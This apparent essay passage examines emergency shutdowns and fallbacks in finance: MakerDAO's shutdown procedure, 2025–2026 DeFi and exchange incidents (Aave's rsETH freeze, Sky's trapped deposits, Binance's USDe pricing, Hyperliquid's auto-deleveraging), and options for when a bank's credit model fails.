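
1. Freeze new vaults, new borrowing, interest on savings and most governance powers. No new liquidations can start, but collateral auctions already under way may finish.
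2. Fix a final price for each type of collateral.
3. Cancel each vault's debt against its collateral at that price, and let the owner withdraw the excess.
4. Wait for the remaining auctions to finish or for someone to cancel them.
5. Divide the collateral that is left by the number of Dai, and let holders exchange each Dai for its share.

Suppose one vault has $150 of collateral and another has $90, and each owes 100 Dai. In a shutdown, the first owner withdraws the $50 above what they owe, which leaves $190 for 200 Dai, or 95 cents each. If Dai holders were paid first, they would get a full dollar per Dai and the first owner would get only $40. MakerDAO chose to protect vault owners so that they would have a reason to keep plenty of collateral even when a shutdown seemed likely. As a result, people who held Dai because it was supposed to be safe bear the loss.

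Under this procedure, the last Dai holder to claim gets the same share as the first, so nobody gains by rushing. This is a clear advantage over the money market fund gates in the previous section.

Shutdown is slow, and it depends on the price feed. MakerDAO's *End* warns that a false price gets through the feed's delay in about half an hour, while shutdown takes over an hour, and concludes that shutdown is not a viable answer to a bad feed. Shutdown could even complete a theft, because an attacker who pushed up the price of some collateral could create Dai against it and then exchange that Dai for a share of the other collateral.

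MakerDAO closed an older version of its token, Sai, in May 2020, after the March crash exposed how thinly it traded. The Block's *MakerDAO shuts down the Single-Collateral DAI system* (2020) describes a vote followed by a grace period of more than two weeks for borrowers to move their loans. Because this shutdown was orderly, it is weak evidence of how one would work during an attack.

MKR holders could once trigger an emergency shutdown by giving up a combined 50,000 MKR. A proposal from Sky (2025), as the project is now called, disabled the trigger by raising the required amount to infinity, and Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* marks the module as deprecated. The proposal also ended the MKR debt auctions that had covered the losses of 2020.

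### Three tests in 2026

On 18 April 2026, an attacker tricked a bridge between blockchains into releasing 116,500 rsETH, a token that represents staked ether, and borrowed against it on Aave. About 85 minutes after the theft, Aave's Guardian began freezing rsETH. According to *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the freeze blocked new deposits and borrowing but still allowed existing loans to be repaid or liquidated, which is the selective pause recommended above.

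It was not enough, because the attacker already had the WETH and other depositors hurried to withdraw theirs. The Guardian later froze WETH too, but the pool had already run out. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* dates this freeze to 02:28 on 19 April, about seven hours after the pool ran out, while Aave's report dates it to about 02:00 on 20 April.

Glassnode cites estimates of $124 million to $230 million in bad debt from the episode, which exists because the rsETH posted as collateral had nothing behind it. Glassnode calls the episode a freeze of liquidity and not a failure of collateral, which is right for depositors who were only unable to withdraw, but not for the bad debt. Liquidators will not repay a loan to obtain collateral that nobody wants, so leaving liquidation switched on protects a pool against falling prices but not against unbacked collateral. The defence against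 unbacked collateral has to be a limit on how much anyone can borrow against one token.

The shortage spread to pools that had no direct losses. On 29 April, Kiln (2026), which runs deposit products on Aave, wrote that three dollar-linked tokens had been almost fully lent out for four days. The pools were solvent, but depositors could not withdraw. AMBCrypto's *Aave restores lending activity as rsETH recovery refills 117K tokens* describes how the shortage later eased as the missing rsETH was gradually replaced.

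In the other kind of case, liquidation is off. *Sky founder's debt leaves $160M stUSDS deposits trapped* (Harrison, 2026) reports that in November, Sky's pool had been fully lent out for several days while its liquidations were paused. The interest rate for borrowers rose from 5% to 25%, which should have pushed them to repay, but the money did not come back. The project's founder reportedly accounts for about half of the debt.

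High interest works poorly as a substitute for liquidation, because borrowers who cannot or will not repay just owe more. Sky's 2025 proposal set the minimum collateral for loans against its own token at 125% of the debt and put the liquidation breaker at its final stage from the start. At 25% a year, interest would use up that margin in twelve months even if the token's price held steady.

Aave's liquidations kept running during the crash of 4 and 5 December 2026. CoinLab's *Aave clears record $399M in liquidations with under $1 of bad debt* (2026), citing the risk adviser LlamaRisk, reports that liquidators repaid a record $399.1 million of debt and left less than $1 of new bad debt. This is good evidence that liquidation can cope with a steep fall in prices when the collateral is genuine and buyers can be found.

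### 10 October 2025 and the traders who lost their gains

The largest wave of forced closures of crypto positions so far began when President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 12% and ether more than 15% within hours. ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) puts automatic liquidations of derivatives at $19 billion, affecting 1.6 million traders, and notes that some analysts suspect the total was twice that. Outages at large exchanges kept some users from closing or hedging their positions.

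Binance, the largest exchange, valued some collateral at the price on its own market. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. At Binance's price, a borrower with 150 USDe and $100 of debt would have appeared to have only $97.50 of collateral and would have been liquidated.

ESMA reports a theory that attackers exploited this flaw and so helped cause the crash. Binance replied that the market hit its low at about 21:20 UTC and that USDe lost its peg only after 21:36, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Data from another exchange, Hyperliquid, support that order of events, as *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places a burst of emergency closures there between 21:16 and 21:21. The flaw probably did not start the crash, but it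 harmed Binance's customers afterwards. Binance paid $283 million in compensation and changed how it values the tokens. Days later it pledged a further $300 million, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

Those closures at Hyperliquid were *automatic deleveraging*, a last resort for exchanges that offer perpetual futures (bets on a price with no expiry date). *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. The exchange should close the position after the price falls 9%, while $100 of the trader's money is left. If the price falls 12% before the exchange closes it, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is short by $200. Once its insurance fund is empty, the exchange closes the positions of traders who bet the other way and uses their gains to cover the shortfall.

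Most exchanges decide which winning traders' positions to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage, the size of the bet relative to the money behind it. A trader with a 50% profit and tenfold leverage is closed out before one with the same profit and twofold leverage. A few exchanges instead reduce all winning positions proportionally, which Chitra finds to be the fairest rule.

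Deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent even when nobody is buying. But the winning position it closes may be somebody's hedge. A trader who owns $1 million of ether and has bet the same amount on a fall in its price has nearly no risk. If the exchange closes that bet, the next 5% drop costs the trader $50,000.

Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than the shortfall required. The estimate depends on the benchmark chosen, and Chitra works for Gauntlet, which sells this kind of risk analysis. It still suggests that the rule was cruder than necessary. Chitra also proves that no rule can fully satisfy solvency, fairness and the exchange's revenue at the same time, so exchanges have to choose beforehand who will lose.

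### When a bank's credit model fails

Banks and consumer lenders use models to approve loans and set interest rates. Most of these loans have no collateral that a program could sell within minutes, and a faulty model does its damage slowly. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and approves 600. A loan that is repaid earns $400, and a default costs $6,000. If 3% of borrowers default, the lender expects to earn about $125,000 a day. If a fault raises the default rate to 10%, the lender's expected result becomes a loss of $144,000 a day, but the defaults may not show up for months. The lender therefore has to watch figures that change immediately, such as the approval rate and the mix of scores.

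When it does find a fault, it can switch off the model in three ways:

| Fallback | Effect on applicants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | Good borrowers lose access to credit | No new bad loans, but no income either |
| Return to an older model | Most get a quick answer | May be out of date or share the fault |
| Send cases to staff | Slower, with room for judgement | Staff cannot handle the volume |

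The passive stop is to refuse every applicant. This is better than using the older model only if more than 6.25% of the borrowers that model approves would default, because a loan's expected profit is zero at that rate. If defaults rose from 3% to 4% under the older model, the lender would still earn about $86,000 a day.

A lender can fall back on an older credit model only if that model still works. Knight Capital made its losses worse by restoring an earlier version of its software that contained the fault. An older credit model will not help if it uses the same corrupted data as the new one, and it may have been retired for treating some applicants unfairly. The lender should keep the older model tested and run it alongside the new one before it is needed.

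Staff face the same problem as Waymo's remote assistants during the blackout. If the lender's staff can decide 300 cases a day, the queue grows by 700 a day. Anyone who applies after the thirteenth day of the outage will wait more than 30 days, the limit US rules generally set for answering a completed application. It works better to have the older model decide the clear cases and pass perhaps 250 doubtful ones to staff each day.

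Lenders should also not turn applicants down because the system is out of service. US lenders have to give specific reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant how to get them, and "the model was unavailable" has nothing to do with the applicant's finances. It is more honest to keep the application open, tell the applicant about the delay and let them try elsewhere.

People with an agreed credit line need different treatment, because they may be counting on it to pay wages or a medical bill. The lender should keep honouring existing limits and stop only the automatic changes to them. Under US rules, a lender can suspend a credit line secured on a home only for certain reasons, such as a large fall in the home's value or a material change in the borrower's finances, and a broken model is not one of those reasons.

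Official guidance calls for fallbacks but leaves their design to the lender. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, expects banks to have procedures for models that underperform, including restrictions on their use. US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk called for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The EU's AI Act treats most systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its rules for these systems mention backup plans and call for a way to halt the system "in a safe state", but don't define what that means for a lender. A reasonable definition would be that the faulty model approves nothing, existing credit lines still work, and every waiting applicant is assigned to a tested model or a member of staff, with a deadline for an answer.
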